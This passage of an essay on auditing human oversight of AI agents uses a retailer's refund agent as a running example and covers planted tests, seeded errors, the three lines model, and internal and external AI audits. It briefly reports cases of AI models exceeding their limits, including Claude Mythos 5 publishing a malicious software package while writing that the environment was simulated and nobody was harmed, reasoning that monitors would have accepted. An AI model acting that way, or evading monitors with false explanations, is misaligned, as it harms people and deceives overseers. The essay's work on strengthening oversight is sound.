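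The retailer can detect this kind of gap with a planted test. Every morning, a fake customer contacts the agent through each route, such as the website, the app and the phone line, and asks for something that the monitor has to flag. If no alert appears within a few minutes, the monitor isn't working on that route. A daily test on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms could have exposed the missing filters within a day.

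However, someone would first have had to put those platforms on the list, and Anthropic had not considered them a source of risk in its February report. The list of routes should therefore come from a source outside the monitoring team, such as the vendor's bill. If the retailer pays for 3.1 million sessions a month and the monitor has records of 2.9 million, someone needs to find the other 200,000.

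### Incidents that nobody was looking for

Anthropic's security incidents show a different gap in coverage. In a letter to the company's chief executive, US congressman Casar (2026) noted that, by Anthropic's own account, an April 2026 incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar asked who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network logs.

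The fourth incident went undetected even longer, from January 2026 until Anthropic found it in August. All four occurred in tests in which the company told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

Anthropic's reviews of sampled transcripts were a poor way to find events this rare. In its first search, Anthropic found three incidents, which consisted of six runs among roughly 141,000. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. The reviewer would still have had to recognise what had happened.

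A much simpler check would have prevented the problem. Before each test, someone can try to reach an outside website from inside the environment and cancel the run if the attempt succeeds. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. The retailer could try to issue a €500 refund from the agent's account to confirm that the payment system enforces the €50 limit.

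A monitor can also run on every case and still accept a false explanation. Anthropic's new offline monitors would have missed the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, because they would have accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Planted tests should therefore include convincing false explanations. At the retailer, the test agent could issue a late refund and write "the store manager has approved this", to see whether the monitor checks for an approval.

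### Did the review change anything?

A review can be correct and still have no effect. To see where fixes stall, the practice checker can trace what followed 20 errors that overseers confirmed last quarter, including whether the customer's account ended up correct, whether somebody fixed the cause and whether the same fault came back. He can also start from 20 serious complaints and look for earlier alerts or reports that nobody acted on.

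The number of closed cases is a poor measure of how well oversight works. Uber acted on every phone violation it recorded but still left other drivers' recordings largely unwatched. After the crash, it put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. The cameras also send a report to a supervisor, who watches the recording. An outside review recommended adding periodic unannounced checks. The NTSB concluded that the second person and the new cameras began to address the failures in oversight, but its conclusion isn't evidence that they prevented crashes.

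If overseers practise on split refunds because they missed many of them, the checker should test whether the training worked by seeding new split refunds a month later and seeing whether the overseers catch a larger share.

### When measures become targets

Any of these measures can stop working once people's pay depends on it. If the retailer sets a minimum review time of two minutes, overseers will learn to leave the window open. If it rewards the hit rate alone, they can flag everything. If it rewards overrides, they will reject sound refunds. In one experiment, about two-thirds of overrides rejected correct advice, so a high override rate does not prove that review is good.

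The retailer can reduce the problem by using several measures that are hard to improve together without doing the work. Flagging everything raises the hit rate, but also the false-alarm rate, so sensitivity doesn't improve. Leaving a window open increases the recorded review time but doesn't catch any seeded errors. Changing the seeded cases often and keeping individual scores out of bonuses also help. An overseer may still learn to recognise seeded cases, so the checker should occasionally compare her hit rate on them with what a second reviewer finds in her real cases.

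Not measuring oversight is also risky. Uber based its performance rewards on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which required anyone to check whether the driver watched the road.

The more serious objection is that monitoring staff can frighten them and encourage them to hide mistakes. Uber encouraged drivers to report their own and their colleagues' violations, although a driver reported for using a phone could be fired. The NTSB didn't investigate whether this discouraged reports, but it very likely did. Once drivers worked alone, they also had little chance to see their colleagues' violations.

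The retailer should tell overseers which checks it runs and what it does with the results. An overseer who misses a seeded error should get a conversation and some practice. Only deliberate deception, such as writing notes on a case the overseer never opened, should lead to discipline. Uber described its new cameras as a coaching tool. Staff will judge such a description by what happens to the first few people with bad results.

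If overseers report fewer of their own mistakes but catch the same share of seeded errors as before, they are probably making as many mistakes and admitting to fewer. The retailer can't detect this from self-reports alone, which is a reason to keep some checks that don't depend on overseers' honesty.

Constant surveillance is also unnecessary for most office work. Uber needed a camera because a driver's attention leaves no other record, but the retailer can learn most of what it needs from order logs and seeded cases.

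### A small set of measures

Six measures are enough for the retailer. Each month, the team spends about 60 hours on the seeded errors and about six on the sample of 59, compared with roughly 3,300 on ordinary alert review in the staffing example. Writing good seeded cases takes extra time. The retailer should decide how it will respond to each result before it sees any, because a busy manager who gets a bad result will usually find a reason to delay.

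| Measure | How often | Result that requires action | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds with a matching monitor record and any required review | Daily, all refunds | Any refund without one | Find the missing record or review; lower the agent's refund limit on that route if the cause isn't clear by the end of the day |
| Planted test on every route to the agent | Daily | No alert | Hold refunds on that route and review everything since the last successful test |
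| Random sample of 59 reviews | Monthly | Any breach of the procedure | Ask the overseer what happened, then check the logs for the same breach across the team |
| Seeded errors and sound cases | Monthly for the team, every 40 errors for each person | Team hit rate below 80%, or a person's whole interval below the qualification standard | Retrain if sensitivity is low; change targets or approval rules if the criterion is too high |
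| Unannounced stop drill | Monthly, mostly nights and weekends | Refunds continue for more than ten minutes after the first bad one | Fix the cause and repeat the drill within a week; keep the agent's refund limit low until it succeeds |
| Confirmed faults that come back after a fix | Quarterly | Any serious fault that returns | The accountable executive decides whether the agent keeps that task |

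## Who should check the oversight team?

The retailer's practice checker reports to the chief risk officer, who also funds the oversight team and decides how much risk to accept. If the checker's tests show that the night shift is too small, he has to tell the person who set its budget. Someone outside that chain of command therefore needs to check the whole arrangement, including the practice checks.

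### The three lines model

Many companies divide this work using the three lines model, which spread through banking and other industries after the financial crisis of 2007–08. Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, applies it to AI companies:

- The first line runs the products and manages the risks they create.
- The second line gives the first line expert help, and also monitors and challenges how it manages risk.
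- The third line is internal audit, which tests the work of the other two and reports to the board.

The retailer's system owner is clearly in the first line, but the oversight team is harder to place. Schuett puts a legal team in the first line if it is itself responsible for compliance, and in the second if it only supports the people who decide. By that test, an overseer who holds refunds does first-line work. The head of customer protection, who writes the rules and watches the results, is in the second line. So is the practice checker, who is independent of the overseers but not of the executive above them.

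A team that writes a procedure tends to test it against its own assumptions. If the procedure requires overseers to open every flagged refund, the team will count how many they opened. It is less likely to check whether the monitor flags the right refunds, because it chose the monitor's settings and a bad result would reflect poorly on its work.

AI developers have a stronger version of this incentive. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that the leading companies' safety policies committed them to pause if their safeguards were inadequate. A pause is extremely expensive, so the people who assess the safeguards have a strong reason to find them adequate. (Anthropic has since weakened its commitment to pause.)

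### What the board needs to hear

Most board members work part-time and depend on executives for information. Schuett argues that internal audit corrects for this. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report.

Suppose the retailer's chief risk officer reports that overseers caught 85% of seeded errors last quarter. The auditors find that every seeded error came with an alert. The figure is correct, but it doesn't show whether overseers catch errors that the monitor misses. A board that saw only the 85% figure might agree to raise the agent's refund limit.

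The auditors' report to the board can be short. It should list serious findings, overdue fixes, risks an executive has chosen to accept, and anything the auditors asked to see but couldn't. The board, or its audit committee, should also appoint the head of internal audit, set their pay and meet them regularly without executives present.

Schuett suggests that internal audit could also be a contact point for whistleblowers. An overseer whose manager keeps telling her not to pause refunds could report this to the auditors without taking confidential information outside the company.

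When Schuett revised his paper in 2024, no frontier AI developer seemed to have an internal audit function, although he had only public information. Large technology companies did have one, but he found that such teams often neglected the harm AI could do to society.

### Designing an internal audit

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, work through the main design choices. The first is what to audit:

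| Level | What auditors would test at an AI developer | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model can really do | Fast | High |
| System | Whether monitoring raises useful alerts and staff can contain an incident | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Whether the right people make the decisions, with the right information | Slowest | Low |

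An audit of oversight should mostly examine the system and governance levels. It needs both because governance can look sound while the controls fail. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit-rating company Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left known security holes open until attackers used them.

The second choice is what auditors may see. Organisation charts and written procedures pose little or moderate security risk, but they show only what is supposed to happen. To learn whether a control works, auditors need incident records and interviews, and often system logs. Some material is dangerous to share, especially a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because a thief could copy them. A developer can let auditors examine such material in a sealed environment for a limited time and record what they do. If the developer still refuses access, Gomez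 and colleagues want the auditors to say that they can give only limited assurance.

Either employees or an outside firm can do the audits. Employees know the company and can see secrets without taking them outside, but outsiders may doubt that they are impartial. An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows less about how the company operates and has to receive sensitive data. Gomez and colleagues favour having an internal head of audit who brings in specialists as needed. Auditors who come from the oversight team should wait before they audit controls they helped to design.

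*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a further separation, with one team estimating how much catastrophic risk a project poses and another auditing how the project manages risk. The proposal is for a hypothetical US government project, but the idea applies to companies too. If the auditors had produced the risk estimate, nobody independent would be left to check it for mistakes. However, separate teams may share less information. For that reason, a 1983 report by the US National Research Council called for a clear distinction between assessing risks and managing them but did not recommend separating the staff. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends separating them anyway and holding weekly joint meetings.

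The last choice is how often to audit. Once a year is normal for high-risk areas, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models were coming out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit of a developer's monitoring could be three models out of date by the next audit. More frequent audits take a lot of staff time. In Gomez and colleagues' sample plan, three audits take 280 days of work, which is more than one person does in a year.

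A company can also order a rapid review after a warning, but the review takes six to eight weeks, which is too slow to stop an incident. If OpenAI had ordered one in late May 2026, when a team first noticed the message board, it might not have finished before the Hugging Face break-in in July. An audit can show that a company has no rule for stopping a test, but someone on duty still has to stop the test.

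### One audit from start to finish

Suppose the retailer's internal auditors examine the rule that an overseer must pause all refunds unless she can show within ten minutes that a serious alert is false.

The auditors start with the rule's aim, which is to limit how much money a faulty agent can pay out. Then they trace the steps between the fault and the pause: the agent makes a bad payment, the monitor raises an alert, and an overseer opens it and either clears it or pauses refunds. Each step can fail, so the auditors ask which steps the rule covers.

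This reveals a design problem before they test anything. The procedure counts the ten minutes from when the overseer opens the alert, so an alert can sit unread for an hour without anyone breaking the rule.

Next they test the rule in practice on last quarter's 120 serious alerts, taken from the monitor's records rather than the team's list. By the team's clock, overseers met the limit in 114 cases, or 95%. Counting from the moment the monitor raised the alert, they met it in only 96, or 80%. The 18 extra failures are alerts that went unopened for too long, and 15 of those came between midnight and 6 a.m.

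The auditors also re-examine the alerts that overseers cleared, since a quick but wrong decision would otherwise count as a success. Then they interview the night shift and learn that its only overseer also answers the phones. Phone records show that she was on a call during 13 of the 15 delays.

The practice checker could have run his tests every month without finding this, because he used the clock in the procedure. The auditors write it up:

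| Part of the finding | Content |
|---|---|
| Rating | High |
| What is wrong | The time limit ignores how long an alert waits; 18 of 120 serious alerts ran over for this reason |
| Cause | One night overseer has two jobs |
| Possible effect | The longest wait was 55 minutes. If the agent were paying out €200 a minute in error, that wait plus the ten minutes allowed would cost €13,000 |
| Recommendation | No serious alert should go more than ten minutes without a decision or a pause |
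| Management's response | Refunds will pause automatically if nobody has decided within ten minutes |
| Owner and due date | Head of customer protection, 31 March |

The recommendation specifies a result and leaves the method to management, because auditors who designed the automatic pause would be auditing their own work next year.

In April the auditors return, trigger a test alert at 3 a.m., leave it unanswered and see whether refunds stop. They also check the real alerts since the change, and close the finding only if both results are good. The chief risk officer could legitimately have decided that a second night worker cost too much and an automatic pause was too disruptive, but the auditors would then have told the board.

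An audit like this depends on records that still exist. In the sample finding from Gomez and colleagues, a company's routine deletion had removed key conversation data before anyone could investigate an incident. The retailer should keep alert records for at least as long as the gap between audits.

### Outside auditors

Internal auditors work for the company they audit, and customers and regulators rarely see their reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent outsiders check the leading developers' safety and security claims, using confidential information. The audits would cover the organisation as well as its models, including how it uses AI internally and makes safety decisions.

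Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and look at the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and recommend that the most advanced reach the second soon. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now.

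Outsiders have already reviewed some AI companies' work. METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at level one. (Three of their paper's many contributors work at METR.) According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on interviews, written answers and a checklist of assumptions, and did not inspect the most sensitive evidence itself. It then assessed where the evidence was strong and where it was limited. METR also used documents alone to review how OpenAI had tested whether someone could retrain one of its open models to be dangerous. METR's visit to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack went deeper, but focused on the agents.

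These reviews are useful, but none tested whether a developer's staff consistently carry out routine oversight. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only ordinary user access, reviews were one-off, and few looked at organisational practices.

Evaluators who work inside a company could fill part of this gap. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to match it. These promises should count for less than a finished review, and their value depends heavily on the terms. Embedded evaluators would be a real check if they could choose what to examine, question the on-call staff and publish without the company's approval. If they need permission for each of these, they may learn a lot but be unable to report it. Working alongside the same people for months also makes it harder to criticise them.

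Legal requirements are arriving slowly, with the Illinois audits not due until 2028.

### Do more checks make oversight better?

Few people know both auditing and AI. Schuett acknowledges this and suggests training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. The shortage is less of a problem when auditing oversight than when auditing models, since an auditor doesn't need to understand neural networks to find that an alert waited 55 minutes. But auditors do need specialists to judge whether a monitor would notice a new kind of attack.

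Both internal and external auditors can struggle to stay independent. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when external auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI evaluators similarly depend on developers for access and sometimes for money. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and they want research into ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the audited company. Until such payment methods exist, a developer needs both kinds of auditor, because management influences each in different ways.

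Many audits check only paperwork, as critics point out, and the Equifax case shows how little good paperwork can mean. This is a reason to give auditors access to logs and let them interview staff. Gomez and colleagues cite audits at Boeing that found staff systematically failing to follow documented procedures for the 737 MAX, which auditors could not have discovered by reading the procedures.

The hardest objection to answer is that extra layers dilute responsibility, as two overseers can when each relies on the other. Schuett quotes a study of the model: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The usual reply is that each job in the model has someone assigned to it, so using the model can expose risks that nobody was managing. This reply holds only if auditors never take over a risk, which is why the finding above has an owner in the oversight team. The checkers should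 also share a plan so that the night shift doesn't have to send the same logs to three people.

The three lines model is common in other industries, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal audit professionals, 75% said their organisation followed the model. Schuett treats this popularity as weak evidence in its favour, but it may be even weaker than he suggests, because regulators began recommending the model after the crisis and companies had to please them.

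There is somewhat better evidence for internal audit alone. Several studies link it to stronger controls and to preventing or detecting fraud. In a survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. But the survey measured perceived risk rather than harm, and companies that invest in audit may be better run anyway. The case for auditing AI oversight therefore rests mostly on argument. That argument is strong enough to justify one independent check with real access, but not many layers of checks.

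### What a small deployer can do

A shop with eight employees has no internal audit, and its owner is a poor judge of whether the agent is under control, having probably chosen it. The proposal by Brundage and colleagues doesn't cover companies that only use other people's models.

The cheapest option is for the bookkeepers of two shops to each spend a day a year checking the other shop's oversight. They sign a confidentiality agreement first, and each shop removes customers' names from the records it shares where possible. A shop that doesn't want another business to see its records can pay an IT consultant instead, as long as the consultant didn't set up the agent.

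One day is enough for a useful audit. The visitor gets the list of refunds from the payment provider, draws a random sample of 59 reviews and repeats them, which takes about six hours. In the remaining time, they send the agent a fake request for a late refund, see who notices, and ask the person on duty to show how they would stop the agent. They write down the worst problem they found, who will fix it and by when, and three months later they ask for proof that it was fixed.

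The shop can't see inside the vendor's model, so it should ask the vendor for any independent audit of it. The owner should check which version the auditors examined and when, and whether they tested anything themselves or relied on the vendor's answers. If the vendor has no audit to share, the shop can keep the agent's refund limit low enough that it could afford a weekend of mistaken refunds.

A growing company can start with an outside firm and hire its own auditors later. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018, then shared the work between its own staff and outsiders, and by 2024 did most of it in-house.
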